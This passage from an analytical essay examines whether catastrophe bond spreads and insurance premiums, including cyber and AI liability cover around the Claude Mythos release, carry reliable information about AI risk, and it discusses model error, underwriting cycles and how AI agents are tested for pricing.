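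Some of the load is predictable too. For the bonds outstanding each June from 2003 to 2018, Tomunen (2021) used 500,000 simulated years of disasters to estimate how closely each bond's losses would move with those of the whole cat bond market. Multiplying this sensitivity by the market's average premium over expected loss explained 71% of the differences in premium between bonds. The result suggests that specialist funds set the price and, as Bodoff and Gan conjectured, charge most for the risks they already hold. If so, they might charge fairly little for a first AI bond, because it would rarely lose money in the same year as their hurricane bonds. Ordinary pension funds might charge more, because the bond's losses could coincide with a fall in AI shares. The premium would therefore depend on which kind of fund bought the bond.

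### How far the price rests on one modeller

Spreads follow modelled losses because investors read the modelled loss in the offering documents before they bid. The correlation shows that they use the estimate but can't show that the estimate is right.

Three companies, RMS, AIR Worldwide and CoreLogic (formerly EQECAT), supply most of the models. AIR's hurricane model, for example, draws a random number of hurricanes for an imaginary year, then draws each one's landfall location, central pressure, size, forward speed and direction. It calculates the wind speed hour by hour at every insured location, estimates the damage to buildings there and adds up the repair costs. The modellers repeat this for thousands of imaginary years. If losses pass a bond's trigger in 250 years out of 10,000, the trigger probability is 2.5%.

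Error accumulates with each step. In 2008 RMS gave Florida's regulators a range for each of its loss estimates, and Etzion and colleagues reproduce these ranges. RMS estimated the hurricane loss with a 1% chance of being reached or exceeded in a year at $44 billion, with a range from $25 billion to $67 billion. The offering documents for a bond with a $44 billion trigger would show a 1% annual chance of triggering. If smaller and larger losses scale in the same proportion, the true probability would be about 2% at the top of the range and just under 0.4% at the bottom.

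Investors could in principle correct for this by consulting several modellers. Lane and Mahul compared resale spreads on the bonds outstanding in March 2008 with both the original estimates of expected losses and new estimates by AIR, which included bonds its competitors had originally modelled. The correlation was 0.60 with the original estimates and 0.52 with the new ones. Lane and Mahul took this to mean that investors still relied mostly on the original estimates. The difference is small, and the data cover only 83 bonds, but if investors had given several estimates equal weight, spreads would probably not have followed the original ones more closely.

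The sponsor usually has a say in which estimate is used. In February 2011 RMS revised its model, partly because it expected warmer seas to bring more hurricanes, and its modelled losses rose. RMS's results had often appeared in the offering documents for American hurricane bonds, but by 2013 AIR had taken over the business, according to a report that Etzion and colleagues quote. AIR had allowed for warmer seas since 2007, but it used hurricane rates from past warm periods instead of a forecast. Sponsors may have had other reasons for switching. Still, by Lane and Mahul's estimate, a sponsor pays about two extra points of spread for each extra point of modelled loss, which gives it a reason to prefer the modeller with the lower figure. If it chooses a modeller for that reason, investors who treat the figure as neutral will underestimate the risk, and so will anyone who infers the risk from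 the price.

### Predicted and actual losses

Of the 612 tranches that Etzion and colleagues examined, ten lost money. Four of the ten failed because the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which had guaranteed the return on their collateral, went bankrupt in 2008. Natural disasters caused the other six losses:

| Tranche | Size | Modelled yearly chance of a loss | Disaster | Principal lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
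| George Town Re | $44.5 million | not available | Windstorm Lothar, 1999 | 3% |
| Avalon Re, class C | $135 million | 4.24% | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 10% |
| Kamp Re 2005 | $190 million | 1.46% | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | 75% |
| Muteki | $300 million | 1.09% | Japanese earthquake, 2011 | 100% |
| Mariah Re 2010-1 | $100 million | 2.57% | American tornadoes, 2011 | 100% |
| Mariah Re 2010-2 | $100 million | 5.41% | American tornadoes, 2011 | 100% |

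Together the six cost investors about $660 million. Even Hurricane Katrina caused losses on only two of the nine outstanding bonds that covered the Gulf of Mexico, because most bonds pay out only when losses are very high.

To compare this with the predictions, Etzion and colleagues first used the Brier score, which weather forecasters use to judge predictions. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The modellers' forecasts scored 0.01. That is close to the perfect score of 0, but any forecast of rare events scores well if it gives low probabilities. A fairer measure compares the score with that of somebody who gives every bond the same probability, in this case 0.9%, roughly the share that lost money:

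skill = 1 − 0.01 / 0.009 = −0.11

A negative number means the constant forecast did better. On this basis, Etzion and colleagues conclude that the models predict no better than guesswork.

Comparing the modellers with a constant 0.9% forecast is too harsh, because that figure comes from the outcomes themselves and nobody could have known it in 1997. An investor who had guessed 3% for every bond would also have scored worse than it. The score also depends on a handful of events. Compared with the constant forecast, a modeller who gives a bond a 5% chance of losing money scores about 0.08 better if it does and about 0.002 worse if it does not, so one loss offsets more than thirty bonds without losses.

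Their second test has a different weakness. They simulated 1,000 alternative histories in which each bond lost money with the probability that its modeller had given. The number of losing bonds ranged from about 5 to 33, and total losses ranged from a few hundred million dollars to nearly $5 billion. The real figures were near the bottom of both ranges, which they took as evidence that the models overstate the risk. But the simulation treated each bond's losses as independent, whereas one storm can hit many bonds. The six losses in the table came from only four disasters. Allowing for shared disasters would make the simulated histories vary much more, and more of them would have few losses. A second flaw works in the opposite direction. The simulation seems to have used each bond's chance of a loss in a single year, although most bonds last about three. Correcting that would raise the predicted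 losses and make the models look more pessimistic.

The sample would be too small even with a perfect test. Suppose a market has 200 bond-years of experience, such as 200 bonds followed for one year each, and the outcomes are independent. About 4 bonds should lose money if the true chance of a loss is 2% a year, and about 8 if it is 4%. But the count would fall between 1 and 8 about 96% of the time at 2%, and between 3 and 14 about 97% of the time at 4%. A count of 6 would barely help tell the two rates apart, because it is only 1.2 times as likely at 4% as at 2%. Even a count of 8 is only about 5 times as likely at 4%. Telling the rates apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes more than 800 independent bond-years.

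If the real market's 612 tranches ran for three years each, they provided about 1,800 bond-years, but bonds exposed to the same storms don't provide independent evidence. If, to use invented numbers, bonds came in groups of ten exposed to the same storms, and outcomes within each group had a correlation of 0.3, the standard adjustment would divide the sample by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7. That would leave the equivalent of fewer than 500 independent bond-years, too few to tell a 2% risk from a 4% risk for the whole market, let alone for one kind of disaster. The managing director of RMS made a similar point, saying that "proving statistical validity requires 100 or more years of supporting data."

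The data are good enough to reject the claim that a catastrophe bond's spread equals its yearly chance of total loss. In early 2008, by Lane and Mahul's figures, investors were earning about $840 million a year on $13.5 billion of bonds, a spread of 6.2%. At that rate, 1,800 bond-years would have brought more than 100 total losses, but there were three. However poor the models are, their estimates were much closer to the truth than the raw spread. The record up to 2016 also gives no sign that modellers understated the risk overall, though it stops before Hurricanes Harvey, Irma, Maria, Ida, Ian and Helene, each of which caused more than $50 billion of damage.

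A count of losses also can't reveal a danger missing from the model until that danger causes a loss. Etzion and colleagues give the example of Fort McMurray in Canada, where actuaries had assumed there was no wildfire risk and premiums included nothing for it. A fire there in 2016 cost insurers $3 billion.

### What prices add to the estimates

The best evidence that cat bond prices carry information comes from the seasonality of hurricanes. AIR expects 82% of the hurricanes that hit the United States to arrive in August, September and October. A bond's expected loss is usually a yearly figure, but its remaining risk depends on how much of the hurricane season is left before it matures.

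A hurricane bond with an expected loss of 2.5% a year that matures at the end of November carries almost a whole year's hurricane risk in its last six months, so on June 1 its expected loss is 5% at an annual rate. By October 1 only 20% of the season's risk remains, spread over two months, and the annual rate is 3%. By November 1 it is 0.6%. If investors pay attention, the spread should fall in the same pattern as the season passes without a storm.

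Herrmann and Hibbeln (2021), in *Seasonality in catastrophe bonds and market‐implied catastrophe arrival frequencies*, found that catastrophe bond spreads move with seasonal changes in expected loss. They calculated seasonal expected loss for 386 bonds issued between 2002 and 2017 and compared it with dealers' quotes. It explained 47% of the movement in spreads for bonds that covered a single type of disaster, and 28% for bonds that covered several. In a smaller set of actual trades from 2015 to 2017, it explained 62% for single-disaster bonds.

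Herrmann and Hibbeln then reversed the calculation and used spreads alone to work out when investors expected hurricanes. The spreads implied that 77% of the risk fell in July to September and 21% in October and November, close to the 76% and 20% in AIR's model. Dealers' quotes for European wind bonds implied that 37% of the risk fell in July to September, although AIR's model has no winter storms in those months. Herrmann and Hibbeln think this is because many of these bonds also cover hail and thunderstorms, which come in summer. If so, the prices correctly reflected a risk that was missing from the winter storm model.

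This result is impressive, and Herrmann and Hibbeln cite a precedent in Richard Roll's 1984 study of orange juice futures, which are contracts to buy or sell juice at a set price on a later date. A hard freeze in Florida kills orange trees, so the price is high in autumn and falls a little with each winter day that passes without one. In both markets, traders had the right probabilities at the right times. But the dates of the hurricane season are public knowledge, and investors can get them from AIR. Herrmann and Hibbeln's study shows that prices reflect what modellers know about timing, but it doesn't test whether prices reflect anything modellers don't know.

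Two other studies tried to use prices to predict disasters. In *Catastrophe bond spread and hurricane arrival frequency*, Chang, Wang and Yu started with a conventional forecast of hurricane numbers that used climate measures such as a slow cycle in Atlantic temperatures. Adding cat bond spreads reduced the forecast errors by about 3%. The improvement is small, but they measured it on hurricanes outside the data used to fit the forecast, which is a harder test than measuring it on the same data.

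*Do CAT Bond Yields Predict Future Catastrophic Events?* uses 743 weeks of American data, from October 2010 to December 2024, to test whether a higher average catastrophe bond spread precedes larger losses from weather disasters. Its controls include stock returns, corporate bond spreads, reinsurers' share prices and the current week's losses. A spread one percentage point higher was associated with about $1.6 billion more in losses two weeks later. The estimates were positive at all twelve horizons, from one week to a year, but they were statistically significant at the 5% level only at one and two weeks, and there was no detectable relationship beyond six weeks.

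The study concludes that cat bond prices have a moderate ability to predict losses and that seasonal patterns don't explain it. The second claim is doubtful. The regression controls for the season with the number of the week, from 1 to 52, multiplied by a constant. A straight line can't represent a risk that rises until September and then falls, so some of the seasonal pattern that Herrmann and Hibbeln found in spreads probably remains in the result. The regression also leaves out the modelled expected loss, although the data include it, so spreads might predict losses only because they reflect the modellers' estimate. Chang and colleagues' study has the same gap, since it compared prices with climate measures and not with what a modeller would have predicted.

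The decisive test of how well prices match risk would compare bonds with the same modelled loss, type of disaster and issue date, and check whether those with higher spreads lose money more often. Six losses in twenty years are too few to run this test on actual outcomes. Resale prices also provide little information. *Trading and Liquidity in the Catastrophe Bond Market* (Herrmann and Hibbeln, 2020) analysed 9,393 trades from 2015 to 2019, about 36 a week for the whole market. Bonds traded less often during the hurricane season, when most news about hurricane risk arrives.

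### Cyber bonds and Claude Mythos

Cyber bonds resemble a possible AI bond in two ways. A flaw in widely used software can hit thousands of policyholders on the same day, and modellers have to learn from a few decades of changing technology instead of a century of storm records. In 2026 these bonds might have shown how investors react to a sudden advance in AI, because Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, was getting a lot of attention from cyber insurers and their customers.

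Cyber catastrophe bonds have shown very little about AI risk so far, because no new ones were issued in the standard format up to September. Evans attributes the gap to conditions in the wider insurance and reinsurance markets. That is plausible, since reinsurance capital is at a record and an insurer that can easily buy ordinary reinsurance has less need of a bond. If this is the reason, sponsors would have stayed away whether or not AI had made cyber attacks more dangerous, so the lack of new bonds is almost no evidence either way. Brittany Baker of the cyber modelling company CyberCube expects catastrophe bond investors to return to cyber risk in time, and regards AI as a factor for the future.

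The lack of new bonds also makes it harder for forecasters to tell whether investors are charging a higher multiple for cyber risk than before Mythos. Each new bond would have come with a new estimate of expected loss and a new spread. The only prices now are those of older bonds, whose published estimates date from before the model's release.

In July, the investment manager Man Group argued that existing cyber catastrophe bonds were structured to withstand the turbulence around Mythos (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). Whether or not that proves right, a stable price for a bond that covers only extreme losses can be a poor guide to changes in ordinary losses. Suppose an insurer pays about $100 million a year in cyber claims, and its bond covers losses between $400 million and $500 million. If AI tools double the ordinary claims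 to $200 million, the insurer and its customers are much worse off, but the bond still pays the insurer nothing in a typical year. The bond's expected loss might rise from 1% to 1.5%, which at a multiple of 3 would raise the spread by 1.5 percentage points.

An outsider would struggle to notice such a rise. Between 2010 and 2024, the average spread on all cat bonds ranged from 3.3% to 11.3%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, while modelled expected losses stayed between about 1% and 2.5%. Subtracting the change in hurricane spreads would remove part of this noise, but the remaining signal would depend on quotes from a few dealers for bonds that rarely trade.

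## Why premiums rise and fall when the risk has not changed

Insurance premiums, like cat bond multiples, often rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the insured risk. Insurance alternates between "hard" markets, in which prices are high and cover is scarce, and "soft" markets, in which prices are low and insurers compete for customers. Insurers call this the underwriting cycle. A forecaster who ignored it could mistake a rise in premiums after a hurricane for evidence that AI risk had grown.

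### How a hurricane could raise the price of AI cover

The invented insurer of AI agents pays a reinsurer $20 million a year for a layer of cover. Suppose the reinsurer also covers hurricanes and has $5 billion of capital. To keep its credit rating, it must hold $1 of capital for every $4 of limits it sells, so it can sell $20 billion of cover. Then a hurricane costs it $1 billion, and it can sell only $16 billion. Its competitors have lost money in the same storm, so buyers want more cover than reinsurers can offer, and the price rises until some buyers give up. At the next renewal, the reinsurer charges the AI insurer $26 million for the same layer. The insurer spreads the extra $6 million over its thousand customers, so the maker of the refund agent pays $106,000 instead of $100,000, even though its agent works exactly as it did before.

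The price would hardly move if the reinsurer could replace the $1 billion at once. Froot and O'Connell (1999), in *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance*, give several reasons why it can't. Investors know less about a company than its managers do, so they tend to take a sale of new shares as a bad sign, and the share price falls. Managers may not want to dilute their control. Capital is also expensive to hold between disasters, partly because of tax. Froot and O'Connell cite research by Gron and Lucas, who found that insurers raise little money by issuing securities when their net worth falls.

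Sellers therefore have to rebuild most of the lost capital from profits, which the higher prices increase. The profits also attract new investors. Once capacity recovers, sellers compete for customers again and the price falls, sometimes below where it started. The expected loss on the refund agent is $50,000 throughout.

The latest cycle in American property and casualty insurance roughly follows this pattern. Insurers lost $22.4 billion on underwriting in the first half of 2023, according to the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. Reinsurance prices for natural catastrophes had jumped that January to perhaps their highest peak ever, according to David Flandro of the broker Howden Re. In the first half of 2026, insurers made an underwriting profit of $38.6 billion. Reinsurance prices had already fallen by about half of their 2023 increase, Flandro told S&P Global.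 Commercial insurance rates worldwide had fallen for eight quarters in a row, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Extend Decline in Q2 2026* (2026).

### Rival explanations

The economists Ralph Winter and Anne Gron developed the explanation based on capital. Gron's 1994 study, as Froot and O'Connell summarise it, found that insurers' profit margins moved with the supply of capacity and not with delays in reporting. The study assumed that market-wide demand for insurance did not change, which is a strong assumption after a disaster.

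Cummins and Outreville showed in 1987 that delays alone can produce a cycle in premiums. Insurers set next year's prices using claims from a year or two ago, and in many American states they also wait for a regulator's approval. Prices therefore lag behind losses, so they can keep rising after losses have peaked and keep falling after losses have begun to grow.

Scott Harrington and Patricia Danzon looked instead at why prices fall too far in soft markets. One possibility is the winner's curse. Suppose ten insurers bid for a policy with an expected loss of $50,000. Their independent estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of $10,000. If every insurer bids its estimate, the lowest bid will average about $34,600, so the winner will lose about $15,400 on average. Experienced insurers add a margin to allow for this, but a newcomer may not, and established insurers may match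 its price to keep their customers. Another possibility is that an insurer close to bankruptcy cuts prices on purpose, because it needs cash now and other people will bear most of the later losses.

Insurers may also learn from a disaster that the risk is greater than they thought, and a higher price afterwards then reflects a new forecast of losses. When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, houses in Homestead withstood the wind less well than some insurers had expected. After the Northridge earthquake in January 1994, projections of the largest possible insured losses rose substantially, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Re 2002* (2002). But catastrophe models were new and reinsurers had few benchmarks, so they tended to charge whatever the market would bear.

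These explanations are compatible, and *Underwriting Cycles*, a review of the theories, notes that little research has compared their importance. A forecaster can learn about the risk from a price change if insurers revised their expectations, but not if capital, delay or careless bidding moved the price.

### Reinsurance prices after Hurricane Andrew

Froot and O'Connell tried to separate the effect of a capital shortage on premiums from the effect of revised expectations of loss. They used 489 reinsurance contracts that the broker Guy Carpenter had arranged for 37 American insurers between 1970 and 1994. For each contract they divided the premium by the expected loss, which gives the equivalent of a cat bond's multiple. To estimate the expected loss, they fitted probability distributions to the frequency and size of disasters since 1949, simulated 1,250 years of earthquakes, fires, hurricanes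 and storms, and calculated what the contract would have paid. In 1993, the year after Hurricane Andrew, the ratio was five to seven times its historical average.

Their test relies on contracts that have little to do with the disaster. A hurricane in Florida may teach insurers something about hurricanes, but it should teach them nothing about earthquakes in California. If revised expectations explain the higher prices, only contracts exposed to hurricanes should become more expensive. If a shortage of capital explains them, earthquake cover should become more expensive too, because the same capital backs both. In simplified form, Froot and O'Connell estimated:

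change in price = β × recent losses + γ × recent losses × the contract's exposure to that kind of loss

A positive β means that everybody pays more after a disaster, and a positive γ means that exposed buyers pay more than others.

In the analysis by region, a $10 billion disaster loss raised the price of every contract by about 19% over the next year. An insurer with all its business in the affected region would have paid only about 4% more than an insurer with none there. In the analysis by type of disaster, the same loss raised all prices by over 40%, with no sign that prices rose more for the exposed contracts. The amount of reinsurance that insurers bought fell by 5% to 16%. After Hurricane Andrew, prices rose more for the five insurers least exposed to hurricanes than for the five most exposed. Californian earthquake cover was also much more expensive in 1993, but that increase was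 not a forecast of more earthquakes, because a Florida hurricane does not make them more likely.

Chichilnisky's *Property Cat Woes Have Financial Solutions* (1997) also reports a fall in the quantity of reinsurance, with the average American catastrophe programme shrinking from about $144.3 million before Hurricane Andrew to $93.7 million by January 1993.

Froot and O'Connell measured expected losses with a distribution that stays the same over time, so if Andrew had convinced reinsurers that every kind of disaster would cost more than they had thought, the result would look like a shortage of capital. PropertyCasualty360 describes something close to this. Later prices favour the capital explanation, though. According to Insurance Journal (2001), an index of American catastrophe reinsurance prices stood at 2.47 in 1994 and at 1.73 in January 2001, after its first increase in seven years.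 The increase was 7.2%, so the index had previously fallen to about 1.6, 35% below its 1994 level. No new evidence had shown that disasters were a third less likely, although better models may have calmed some of the panic of 1993.

### Whether anyone can forecast the cycle

If the cycle had a regular length, a forecaster could subtract it from the price. Economists have looked for one by fitting an equation to insurers' yearly results:

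Xₜ = a + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + b₂Xₜ₋₂

Here Xₜ is the ratio of premiums to losses in year t. If b₁² + 4b₂ is negative, the ratio moves in waves, and the length of each wave in years is:

2π / arccos(b₁ / (2√(−b₂)))

For example, if b₁ = 0.7 and b₂ = −0.5, the cycle lasts six years. A ratio that was average last year and is 10 points above average this year would be 7 points above average next year, back to average the year after, and almost 4 points below average in the third year.

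Boyer, Jacquier and Van Norden (2012), in *Are Underwriting Cycles Real and Forecastable?*, concluded that estimates of this kind are no evidence of a cycle and that the data are consistent with no cyclicality at all. It is easy to see how the method could mislead. Fitted to thirty years of pure random noise, the equation gives a negative value of b₁² + 4b₂ about half the time, so half of all imaginary insurance markets without a cycle would appear to have one. Boyer and Owadally (2015), in *Underwriting Apophenia and Cryptids*, reviewed the published studies and also found little evidence of regular cycles. ("Apophenia" means seeing patterns in noise.)

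Defenders of the cycle reply that hard and soft markets can be real without forming a regular wave. A market might stay soft for three years or twelve, until a large loss ends it, and some later models allow for this by letting the market switch between two states. These models fit the reinsurance prices of the 1990s better than a wave does, but they don't make the next switch easier to predict. Even specialists with excellent data find prediction hard. Howden Re's forecasts of cyber insurance rates missed by more than 8 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, although its forecast for 2026, a fall of 4.9%, is close to its mid-year estimate of a 5.4% fall (both figures are from Howden Re's *Cyber's next phase starts here*).

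### Cyber insurance from 2020 to early 2026

Cyber insurance shows how the cycle affects the price of a risk that AI directly influences. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, surged during the pandemic, and cyber insurers' losses rose with them. Prices quickly followed, climbing steeply in 2020 and 2021. Carlo Ramadoro of the broker Lockton told Insurance Times that rates had doubled "overnight". American cyber premiums grew by nearly 61% in 2021, according to the NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market*.

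Cyber insurance prices then fell for years while attacks continued to increase. By mid-2024 they were 15% below their 2022 peak, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Cyber insurance prices fall 15%* (2024). Lockton's customers paid 11% less on average in 2025. British authorities counted 129% more "nationally significant" cyber incidents in the twelve months to that August than in the year before. Jimenez-Sanchez (2026), in *Cyber insurance rates decline despite surge in claims*, quotes Lockton calling this a "rare divergence between underlying risk and insurance pricing". An attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month in 2025 didn't raise prices either. One reason, according to Dyson (2026), is that some victims of that year's big attacks had little or no insurance, so insurers paid little.

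*Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that American claims also rose in 2025, by 20% to 56,323, but the number of policies rose 33%, so claims per policy fell by about a tenth. Most of the new policies were small additions to other commercial insurance, which probably explains the fall. The loss ratio, which is the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, rose from 48.7% to 53%. Part of that rise comes from price cuts. Howden Re estimates that American rates were falling by about 4% a year, and a 4% cut alone would have raised the ratio to 50.7%, which is nearly half the increase.

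At a loss ratio of 53%, insurers collected $1.89 for every dollar of claims, down from $2.05 a year earlier. Competition was reducing the load, the part of the premium above expected claims. Few insurers were selling cover for less than they expected to pay out, though some either did so or had unexpectedly high claims. Berkshire Hathaway's loss ratio was 88% and Beazley's was 16%. The gap could come from the winner's curse, different kinds of customer or a few large claims.

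Howden Re found that the price of cyber stop-loss reinsurance fell by 15% to 20% in the January 2026 renewals, after a year without losses in that part of the market. This reinsurance pays when an insurer's total claims for the year pass a set level. One year without losses should barely change anyone's estimate of such a rare event. Suppose a reinsurer thinks the yearly chance of a loss is equally likely to be 5% or 10%, an average of 7.5%. A year without a loss has a 95% probability in the first case and 90% in the second, so the reinsurer's average should fall only to 7.4%. Nearly all of the price cut must have had another cause, probably competition among reinsurers with capital to spare.

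Two changes may partly justify the falling prices. The first is better security, which insurers often require. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* credits it with limiting the damage from attacks, so a typical customer may be safer than in 2021 even if attackers are more active. The second is a change in the policies themselves, although sources disagree about its direction. An underwriter at the insurer Markel told Dyson that cover was "broader than ever", which would mean that the price of a given amount of cover has fallen by more than premiums have. Snape (2026), in *Cyber’s soft market is masking a coverage squeeze*, warns that cheap policies may hide exclusions and low limits for companies that depend on outside technology. If such a company's premium fell by 4% while its cover shrank by 10%, it would be paying more for each unit of cover.

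### Cyber prices after Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. In October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that AI had increased cyber risk tenfold. Sellers (2026) noted in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* that Dimon's warnings hadn't yet affected cyber insurance prices. Hemenway (2026) reported in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization* that cyber rates worldwide fell another 4% in the third quarter, their thirteenth quarterly fall in a row. American rates stopped falling, but they were already nearly flat in the first quarter, before the Mythos announcement.

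These figures come from the broker Marsh, which compares each quarter's rates with those of a year earlier. A flat third-quarter figure could therefore hide a fall before April and a rise since. Marsh noticed underwriters looking more closely at cyber risks linked to AI, but nothing in the prices suggests that insurers expect anything close to ten times as many claims.

They may be right. *Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) reports that Jim Williamson, the chief executive of an insurance company, said in June that the media tended to exaggerate such dangers. He also thinks defenders have the advantage. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of what insurers pay. Ransomware victims reached a record 2,760 in the third quarter, according to *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026). But among clients of the security company GuidePoint, the share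 who paid a ransom fell from 50% to 21% in a year, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. The expected ransom per case therefore fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. That calculation rests on only about six payments, and it leaves out the cost of lost business, which is often larger.

Or insurers may be worried but unable to charge more, because a competitor with spare capital would take the customer. Either way, a forecaster learns little from the flat prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rates had a 90% chance of staying flat or falling if Mythos made no difference to claims, and a 70% chance if it raised expected claims by a third. A forecaster who thought both cases equally likely beforehand would lower the probability that Mythos raised claims only from 50% to 44%.

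In the ransomware years, cyber premiums rose fast, but only after losses had risen. They have shown no sign of moving ahead of losses since, and insurers speak as if they don't intend to raise them in advance. David Warr of the insurer QBE told Dyson that the market would respond if claims kept becoming more frequent. Cyber premiums will therefore probably rise only after AI-driven attacks have led to claims, which is too late to give early warning.

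### Correcting for the cycle

Comparing cyber with other kinds of insurance in the same quarter removes some of the effect of capital. The table uses Marsh's figures from Hemenway and from *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026).

| Change from a year earlier | Q4 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All commercial insurance | −4% | −5% |
| Cyber, worldwide | −7% | −4% |
| Cyber minus all commercial | −3 points | +1 point |
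| Cyber, United States | −3% | 0% |

Cyber insurance rates went from falling faster than the market to falling slightly more slowly, which is weak evidence that insurers have become more worried about cyber risk. The comparison depends heavily on the benchmark. In the third quarter of 2026, property rates fell by 10%, while rates for casualty insurance, which covers liability for injuries and damage, rose by 1%. Cyber insurance therefore became about 6 percentage points more expensive relative to property and 5 points cheaper relative to casualty. Casualty is a poor benchmark because American lawsuits were raising its expected losses. Property is better because one mild hurricane season barely changes the chance of another hurricane. It is still imperfect, because a mild season adds most to the capital of property insurers.

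Relative prices within cyber insurance avoid this problem, because a shortage of capital should affect all cyber customers in roughly the same way. If AI made attacks on hospitals much easier, hospitals' premiums should rise relative to those of retailers, and Warr expects insurers to raise prices industry by industry. But competition can distort these comparisons too. In early 2026, prices fell 19% for British companies with revenues of £1 billion to £5 billion, compared with 7% on average. Someone who ignored competition would take this to mean that large companies had become much safer.

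American claims suggest the opposite. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the insurer Chubb's average claim for companies with revenues of at least $1 billion doubled from about $2.2 million in 2024 to $4.4 million in 2025. The number of claims per 100 policies fell from 15 to 10, but their total cost still rose by a third, from $33 million to $44 million. The countries differ, but the British discounts more likely arose because insurers were competing hardest for the largest customers.

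Tracking capital helps a forecaster decide how much weight to give a price change. Suppose cyber rates rise by 10% in a year. If reinsurers have just lost a large part of their capital to a hurricane, the rise might have an 80% probability if AI has made attacks much worse and 60% if it hasn't, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If capital is plentiful and most other prices are falling, the probabilities might be 30% and 3%, a ratio of 10. These numbers are also invented, but the ratio is lower in the first case because a shortage of capital can explain the rise even if AI hasn't made attacks much worse.

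Late 2026 is the second kind of market. Reinsurance capital is at a record, and natural catastrophes cost insurers $92 billion in the first nine months of the year, 29% below the ten-year average (Insurance Journal, *Global Insured Catastrophe Losses Fall to Lowest 9-Month Level Since 2019*, 2026). If cyber prices rose sharply in the January 2027 renewals without a disaster to explain the increase, that would be much stronger evidence that AI risk is growing than the flat prices of 2026 are that AI is safe.

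## What AI insurance costs and how much of it can be bought

Cyber premiums reflect AI risk only through the cost of cyber attacks. Some insurers now sell cover for the failures of AI systems themselves, and its price should reflect AI risk more directly. So far that price is a weak signal, because insurers quote most commercial cover privately and sell little AI cover to the companies that build the most powerful models.

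### What insurers sell

The simplest AI cover is the performance guarantee. Suppose a software company promises that its tool will catch 95% of fraudulent refund requests. If the tool catches only 90%, the insurer pays the compensation the company owes its customers. The German reinsurer Munich Re sells these guarantees. They are relatively easy to price, because the insurer can run the tool on old requests known to be fraudulent and count how many it catches. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that a few insurers have offered such guarantees for years, but that they don't address the safety risks many people hope liability insurance will cover.

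For broader risks, some insurers are adding AI to their cyber and liability policies, while others sell standalone policies that combine several kinds of cover. It is too early to tell which approach will win, according to Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the Geneva Association, a group of insurance and reinsurance chief executives. The Institute for Law & AI names four start-ups that compete to help insurers price AI risk and provide dedicated cover: the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch. Most of the new policies cover only specific risks, and ordinary policies may already have covered many of them, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026). The premium for an AI policy may therefore be only part of what a company pays to insure its AI, with the rest included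 in its general liability premium.

Insurers usually quote commercial cover privately, to one customer at a time through a broker, so forecasters can't see most prices. Woods, Moore and Simpson could infer losses from cyber premiums because insurers had filed their rates with California's regulator. Specialist cover for new risks often comes from "surplus lines" insurers, which most American states exempt from filing rates. If an insurer adds AI cover to a filed cyber policy, however, the filing should show the extra charge.

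A forecaster who obtained the premiums would have to adjust them for how much AI each customer uses. Companies' spending on frontier AI (the most capable models) grew by over 300% in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. If a typical company's premium stayed the same that year, its premium per dollar of AI spending fell by about three quarters.

### Setting a premium without past claims

An underwriter who insures shops against fire can look up how often similar shops have burned down. Nobody has comparable records for AI agents, and such records would soon be out of date. According to Trout and colleagues, the tasks that agents can complete alone double in length roughly every four months, so they become about eight times as long during a one-year policy. They recommend that insurers test the customer's system and use its scores in place of claims data.

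For example, suppose the refund agent handles 2 million conversations a year. The underwriter runs 10,000 simulated conversations, and in four of them the agent promises a refund that nobody owes. At that rate it will make about 800 such mistakes a year. The underwriter guesses that one mistake in 8,000 leads to a lawsuit, and that a lawsuit costs $500,000 on average:

2,000,000 × (4 / 10,000) × (1 / 8,000) × $500,000 = $50,000

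Doubling this expected loss to add the load gives the $100,000 premium.

The test gives only a rough estimate of one of these numbers, the mistake rate. An agent that makes anywhere from 1 to 10 mistakes per 10,000 conversations could plausibly make four in the test, so the expected loss could be as low as $14,000 or as high as $128,000. If a test of a million conversations found 400 mistakes, the range would narrow to between $45,000 and $55,000. But no test of the agent can show how often angry shops will sue or how much a court will award. The underwriter has to estimate those numbers from other kinds of lawsuit.

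Testing is much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose the agent never leaks the shops' customer data in the 10,000 simulated conversations. The underwriter can be 95% confident only that it leaks data in fewer than 3 conversations per 10,000, which could still mean up to 600 leaks a year. Showing that leaks happen less than once a year would take about 6 million conversations without a leak, and the conversations would have to resemble real use, including attacks that haven't been invented yet.

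The underwriter also has to consider accumulation, the risk that many customers claim at once. Trout and colleagues want specialist modellers to help insurers work out a charge for this risk. Until that is possible, they advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model's supplier, which would also remove accumulation risk from the price.

### Whether insurers will test their customers

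Schwarcz, a professor of insurance law, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that many insurers will do this work. They expect insurers to base AI premiums on crude measures such as a customer's size and industry, because cyber insurers did.

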